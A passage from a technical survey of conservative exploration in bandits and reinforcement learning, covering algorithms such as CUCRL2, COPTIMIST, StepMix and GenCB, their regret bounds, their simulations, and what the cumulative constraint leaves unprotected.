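where r₀ is the baseline's lowest value from any starting state and Δ₀ is the smallest amount by which it falls short of optimal. The numerator can be very large. For a grid of 12 squares with four possible moves and episodes of ten steps, it is 57.6 million. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, later showed that this bound is not the best possible, and *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) studies a stricter constraint that applies to each episode separately.

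### Simulations

Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithms on three small simulated problems. In the inventory problem, a manager with room for six items decides each month how many to order, without knowing the demand. The baseline restocks to four items and has a gain of 0.565, about 6% below the optimal 0.603. In results averaged over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 first followed the baseline, then alternated between the baseline and optimistic policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It reached this last phase sooner when α was larger. CUCRL2 never violated the constraint, while UCRL2 violated it in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

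In this test, CUCRL2 re-evaluated its past policies at every episode, so the regret proof does not apply to the version tested. Re-evaluation does not by itself weaken the safety guarantee, because the lower bounds remain valid as long as the true MDP stays in the plausible set. However, the average-reward experiments also used simpler confidence intervals than the proof does, so the absence of violations is an empirical result rather than a direct check of the theorem.

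The maintenance problem has 121 states, which describe how worn a machine's components are, and four actions. The baseline replaces components once they reach a certain level of wear, but takes a random action 30% of the time. Its gain is 0.82, compared with an optimal gain of 0.89. With a very strict α of 0.001, UCRL2 violated the constraint 53% of the time during the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures. CUCRL2 explored more slowly and never violated the constraint.

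The experiment with fixed-length episodes used a three-by-four grid with a goal and a pit, and a baseline that walks around the pit. With α = 0.05, UCB-VI violated the constraint in 83% of the first 300 episodes.

### Conservative learning without a model

Both algorithms estimate every transition probability, which is practical only when there are few states. The 2020 paper ended with the open question of whether a model-free algorithm, which does not estimate transitions, could be conservative and still have regret of order √T. The safety test makes this difficult because it requires a lower bound on the value of the policies the learner has played, whereas many model-free methods estimate the value of the optimal policy.

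In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023), Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues showed that it is possible for fixed-length episodes. Garcelon is the only author who also worked on the 2020 papers. The paper's algorithm, COPTIMIST, uses importance sampling, which estimates the value of one policy from episodes played with others. It weights each episode by how likely the policy under evaluation was to produce it, relative to the policies the learner used. The transition probabilities appear in both likelihoods and cancel, so the learner does not need to know them.

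The weights can become extreme. If the new policy gives each recorded action a probability of 0.8 and the old one gave it 0.5, an episode of three decisions gets a weight of about 4, and an episode of 20 decisions gets a weight of about 12,000. COPTIMIST caps the weights, which introduces some bias but makes the estimate more stable. It then chooses and tests policies with the same two-step rule that Conservative UCB applies to arms.

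The theorem assumes that the baseline is not already optimal and that every policy the learner might choose overlaps enough with those it has played. If the policies have continuous parameters, these must lie in a bounded region and small changes in them must have limited effects on value. In the most favourable case, which requires the weights to have bounded variance, the regret after K episodes is of order

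√K + Δ/[αJ(αJ + Δ)],

where J is the baseline's value and Δ is its shortfall from optimal. This omits logarithms and factors that depend on the policies and the episode length. The constraint holds in every episode with high probability.

In a gridworld test with α = 0.1, neither COPTIMIST nor CUCB-VI violated the constraint, and CUCB-VI had lower regret. COPTIMIST could also handle a task with continuous states, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. It didn't violate the constraint there either, but Daoudi and colleagues had capped the theoretical confidence intervals because they were too wide, which gives up the formal guarantee. With wider intervals, the algorithm still found the optimal solution but needed more than 5,000 iterations.

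An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (Azize and Gaizi, 2021), illustrates how the constraint can limit the harm from a badly designed learner. Azize and Gaizi ran a similar algorithm on the inventory problem with policies linear in the state, although the best policy is a threshold rule. Without the constraint, the learner did worse than the baseline and its regret grew in proportion to time, but adding the constraint kept regret close to the baseline's.

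Daoudi and colleagues acknowledge that COPTIMIST does not scale to high-dimensional problems. For these, they propose using neural networks to estimate a policy's value from past data, and measuring uncertainty by how much several estimates disagree. This method has no guarantee comparable to COPTIMIST's. In simulated locomotion tasks, the learner met the constraint most of the time, and Daoudi and colleagues had to tighten the required level because the networks tended to overestimate value.

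## What the constraint costs and what it leaves unprotected

The regret bounds for CLUCB2 and CUCB-VI come from separate proofs, but the constraint adds a similar term to both. In a 2022 paper, Yang, Garcelon, Pirotta, Lazaric and others derived this term from a single argument about the budget. The argument covers bandits and MDPs with episodes of fixed length, and it also gives a lower bound on the regret that the constraint adds for any conservative learner.

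### The price of the constraint

Suppose a learner explores in n rounds and plays the baseline in m others. (In an MDP, a round is an episode.) Let μ₀ be the baseline's mean reward and Δ₀ the amount by which it falls short of optimal. Optimal play earns μ₀ + Δ₀ per round and the constraint requires only (1 − α)μ₀, so an exploratory round can have a regret of Δ₀ + αμ₀ without reducing the budget. If the total regret of exploration is √(Cn), the baseline rounds, which add αμ₀ each, must satisfy

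αμ₀m ≥ √(Cn) − n(Δ₀ + αμ₀).

C measures how hard the problem is. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is the number of arms in an ordinary bandit, d² in a d-dimensional linear bandit, and H³SA in an MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps.

The right-hand side rises at first, while the learner makes many mistakes, and later falls. It peaks at n = C/[4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)²], and the number of baseline rounds that covers the peak is

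m = C/[4αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)].

Each of these rounds adds Δ₀ to the regret, so the constraint adds Δ₀m in total. This does not grow with the horizon.

If C = 10, μ₀ = 0.5, Δ₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, and constants are ignored, the shortfall peaks at 20 after 160 exploratory rounds. Covering it takes 800 baseline rounds, which add 80 to the regret. After 640 exploratory rounds the shortfall is gone, and the learner never needs the baseline again. With α = 0.01, the learner needs about 4,760 baseline rounds, which add 476 to the regret. Over a million rounds, the ordinary regret √(Cn) is about 3,160, so even the stricter constraint adds only 15%, but over 20,000 rounds it more than doubles the regret.

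The quality of the baseline affects the two quantities in opposite ways:

| Baseline's shortfall Δ₀ | Baseline rounds, α = 0.05 | Added regret, α = 0.05 | Baseline rounds, α = 0.01 | Added regret, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,846 | 4 | 83,333 | 83 |
| 0.01 | 2,857 | 29 | 33,333 | 333 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 80 | 4,762 | 476 |
| 0.4 | 235 | 94 | 1,235 | 494 |

If the baseline is nearly optimal, exploration can't improve on it much, so the learner needs many baseline rounds to rebuild the budget, but each of them loses almost nothing. If the baseline is poor, each baseline round loses more, but the learner soon finds something better. The added regret never exceeds C/(4αμ₀), which is 100 for α = 0.05 and 500 for α = 0.01.

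This calculation also improves Wu and colleagues' BudgetFirst, which plays the baseline until it has saved enough to absorb the worst regret of the whole run. In the example, a run of a million rounds needs about 126,000 baseline rounds. Yang and colleagues point out that the learner only has to cover the peak, so 800 are enough. Their version, Budget-Exploration, plays the baseline for 800 rounds and then runs an ordinary algorithm without a safety test.

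Budget-Exploration needs Δ₀ as an input, but a company that knew how far its system fell short of optimal would already know a good deal about the alternatives. A second algorithm, LCBCE, doesn't need Δ₀ because it tests each exploratory policy with lower confidence bounds, as Conservative UCB does. Its regret bound has the same order, but the constant can matter. If the lower bounds understate past rewards by √(Cn), the first term on the right-hand side doubles and the number of baseline rounds quadruples, from 800 to 3,200.

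### Lower bounds and optimality

To show that no algorithm can avoid this price, Yang and colleagues start from a known lower bound for unconstrained learning, according to which every learner has regret of at least order √(Cn) on some instance of the problem. The exploratory rounds of a conservative learner, taken by themselves, are also the work of a learner, so the same lower bound applies to them. In the example, they produce a shortfall of order 20 by round 160, and only baseline rounds can cover it. A learner that plays the baseline more often than the formula requires pays at least the same price directly. The total regret is therefore at least of order

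√(CT) + CΔ₀/[αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)]

after T rounds, once T is large enough.

Wu and colleagues had proved a lower bound for ordinary bandits by constructing hard instances. Their bound, of order K/(αμ₀) for K arms, lacks the newer bound's factor Δ₀/(Δ₀ + αμ₀), which makes the extra regret from the constraint small when the baseline is good. The two bounds are consistent because this factor is above 0.9 in all of Wu and colleagues' hard instances. The newer proof does not rely on specially constructed instances, and it gave the first lower bounds for conservative linear bandits and MDPs.

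For linear bandits, Yang and colleagues report that the existing algorithms are optimal because they match the lower bound. This is correct for CLUCB if the baseline's shortfall is the same in every round. Kazerouni and colleagues state a regret bound for CLUCB with a duplicated factor, a typo that Garcelon and colleagues point out, but the proof limits the number of baseline rounds to order d²/[αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)], which matches the lower bound.

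For CLUCB2, the claim does not hold for every Δ₀. The proved upper bound on the regret that the constraint adds is of order Δ₀d²/(αμ₀)², which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/(αμ₀). In the example, this factor is 5 at α = 0.05 and 21 at α = 0.01. The bounds match only if the baseline's shortfall Δ₀ is at most of order αμ₀, the loss that the constraint allows per round. The gap may come from the proof rather than the algorithm, since CLUCB2 had lower regret than CLUCB in simulations.

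For MDPs with fixed-length episodes, the lower bound on the regret added by the constraint contains H³SA, whereas the bound for CUCB-VI contains H⁵S²A. In the earlier grid example, H³SA is 48,000, which is smaller than H⁵S²A by a factor of H²S = 1,200. Yang and colleagues conclude that CUCB-VI's dependence on the size of the problem is not optimal, and prove a bound with H³SA for LCBCE when it uses a more refined version of UCB-VI.

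### What a cumulative total permits

The constraint adds little regret partly because it is lenient. After playing the baseline for 10,000 rounds at α = 0.05, a learner has a budget equal to 500 rounds of baseline reward. Each round that earns nothing uses up 0.95 of a round's baseline reward, so the learner could earn nothing for the next 526 rounds and still comply. A learner that has beaten the baseline can go even longer without reward. If the baseline earned 0.5 per round and the learner had spent the 10,000 rounds on an arm that earned 0.6, it could then earn nothing for 2,631 rounds.

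The total also combines rewards from all users. If one group provides 5% of the baseline's reward, a learner that matches the baseline for everyone else could earn nothing from this group indefinitely without violating the constraint.

The algorithms would not normally behave like this, because they also keep regret low. But the constraint does not guarantee a manager a minimum income every month or acceptable service for every user.

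### Requirements for each round or episode

A stricter rule would require the expected reward in every round to reach (1 − α)μ₀. Du and colleagues cite work by Khezeli and Bitar (2020) that uses this kind of restriction. In an ordinary bandit, the rule would stop a learner from choosing an untried arm with certainty, since the arm might be worth nothing. The learner would have to randomise, playing the untried arm with probability α and the baseline otherwise, as in the A/B test from the web company example. At α = 0.05 this yields one trial in 20 rounds, the same rate as the cumulative rule allows for an arm that might be worthless. However, the learner can no longer use surplus reward from earlier rounds to run a series of trials.

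In an MDP, the learner can instead change part of a policy. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration* requires the expected reward of every episode to be at least γ, a level κ below the baseline's value. Its main algorithm, StepMix, uses policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps of an episode and the optimistic policy for the rest. It finds the earliest switch for which the lower confidence bound on the policy's expected reward is at least γ. With a certain probability, it then switches one step earlier.

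For example, suppose γ is 2.2 and the lower bound is 2.3 for switching after step 3 and 1.8 for switching after step 2. StepMix then uses the optimistic action at step 3 with probability (2.3 − 2.2)/(2.3 − 1.8) = 0.2, which makes the episode's lower bound exactly 2.2. As the estimates improve, the switch comes earlier, until the learner follows the optimistic policy throughout.

With high probability, StepMix meets the requirement in every episode. After K episodes, its regret is at most of order

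√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ),

ignoring logarithms. The stricter rule therefore leaves the leading term unchanged. By contrast, two earlier algorithms for general constrained MDPs, which also avoid violations, have bounds in which 1/κ multiplies the √K term.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* describes the added regret as matching the lower bound for the cumulative constraint up to a constant. As with CLUCB2, this match requires Δ₀ to be at most of order κ. The lower bound also lacks the S/κ term. Such a term arises when an algorithm has extra regret in its early episodes, which Yang and colleagues rule out by assuming that regret is below √(Cn) from the start.

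EpsMix, a simpler algorithm in the same paper, randomly selects either the optimistic policy or the baseline at the start of each episode. If the optimistic policy has a lower bound of 1.0 and the baseline has one of 2.5, EpsMix runs the optimistic policy with probability 0.2, which gives an average of 2.2. The guarantee holds only on average over this selection, so one episode in five may use a policy worth much less than γ.

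In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps, both algorithms converged to the optimal policy without violating the requirement, and EpsMix was slightly faster. An unconstrained learner violated the requirement in early episodes.

The paper's motivating example is a robot that should not suffer damage while it learns to walk. Even StepMix does not ensure this, because it protects only the expected reward of each episode, and a policy with a high expected reward can still sometimes make the robot fall.

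### Protecting the reward actually received

An investor or a start-up with debts may care about the money they actually receive, not its expected value. For this case, Du and colleagues designed GenCB, which tests received rewards instead of estimates. GenCB always satisfies its constraint, and they proved that it adds only a constant to the expected regret of the underlying bandit algorithm. For linear bandits, the constant is of order d²/α, ignoring logarithms. It does not depend on a permitted failure probability δ, whereas the added regret of CLUCB and CLUCB2 grows as δ shrinks.

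The certainty depends on the default arm, which must give a known constant reward, as a bank deposit does. Du and colleagues note that the reward may vary within a known interval if its lower end is above zero. A recommender that earns either a click or nothing does not qualify, because its first recommendation might earn nothing even under the baseline, so no algorithm could guarantee a positive total after one round.

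GenCB's constraint is still cumulative, so after 10,000 rounds of the default arm, it too would allow 526 rounds without any reward. Du and colleagues address fluctuations separately, with an algorithm that measures performance by the mean and variance of rewards.

### When the baseline's value is uncertain

Most of these guarantees assume that the learner knows what the baseline earns. Garcelon and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a company can estimate the amount from historical data. But when α is small, the guarantee is sensitive to errors in that estimate. If the company believes its baseline earns 0.48 when it earns 0.5, a learner with α = 0.05 must earn at least 0.456 per round. That is 91.2% of the true value, so the permitted loss is nearly 9% instead of 5%.

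The alternative is to estimate the baseline during learning. For CLUCB2, Garcelon and colleagues refer to the method of Kazerouni and colleagues, which compares the lowest plausible reward of the exploratory actions with the highest plausible reward of the baseline's actions in the same rounds. Kazerouni and colleagues proved that regret still grows at the same rate with the horizon, but the added constant is of order Δ₀d²/(αμ₀)², so in the example the bound is looser by the same factor of 5 as CLUCB2's.

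Cheng showed that estimating the proposed action and the baseline separately can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the two are identical and the learner knows only that their mean is between 0.4 and 0.6. With α = 0.05, the separate comparison gives 0.4 − 0.95 × 0.6 = −0.17, which suggests that the action might use up budget. But because both have the same mean, the action must add at least 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 to the budget. Cheng's test avoids the double counting by using the same parameter vector for both when it minimizes the difference over the confidence set.

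In linear simulations with varied historical data, this change alone reduced the share of baseline rounds from 88.2% to 19.4%. When the historical data came only from the baseline, it reduced the share only from 94.1% to 91.8%, because the learner had too little data on the alternatives and its early pessimistic estimates stayed in the budget. Most of the drop to 12% in that case came from re-evaluating all past choices with current data.

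Cheng proved that the method satisfies the constraint with high probability, but gave no regret bound. The simulated rewards were linear and did not drift, so the results do not show how the method would perform if the baseline's value changed, which is when historical data are least reliable.

When a company has records of safe past behaviour but no explicit baseline policy, StepMix can learn a baseline from the records and still satisfy its constraint, if there are enough of them. The theorem requires on the order of H⁵SA/κ² recorded episodes, where κ is now half the margin between the past behaviour's value and γ. With five states, five actions, three steps and κ = 0.1, this is about 600,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the simulations, 5,000 to 8,000 episodes were enough.

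### Preference feedback

When users report only which of two items they prefer, the learner cannot observe a baseline's reward. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* proves that the safety test from CLUCB can then fail completely. Comparisons show differences in utility but not its overall level, so the lower bound on total utility may stay loose no matter how much data the learner collects. The learner can then keep choosing the baseline, which makes its regret grow in proportion to time.

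The paper's algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, instead bounds how far a pair of items falls short of the best available item, which depends only on differences in utility. An item's score is its probability of beating the best item, so the best item scores 0.5 and any item with nearly the same utility scores close to 0.5. MaxInP-BC satisfies the constraint at all times with high probability, and the constraint adds a constant to its regret. That constant can be very large because it contains 1/c², where c is the smallest slope of the curve that converts utility differences into probabilities. If utilities differ by up to 4, 1/c² is about 3,200.

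In simulations with 50 items and α = 0.05, an unconstrained learner's total score fell to 83.9% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about 100 rounds. The constrained algorithm, MaxInP-BC, never fell below 99.1%, but its regret after 10,000 rounds was 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's. A second constrained algorithm, for more general utilities, also met its constraint but had 2.69 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart. Both constrained algorithms used tuned confidence widths that the theorems do not cover.

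Since the constraint counts only the better item in each pair, the other one can be poor in every round. The constraint also applies to the running total, so a long good period can offset a later run of pairs in which both items are poor. A version that requires every pair to meet the baseline's standard is still an open problem, as are lower bounds on the regret that the constraint adds under preference feedback.
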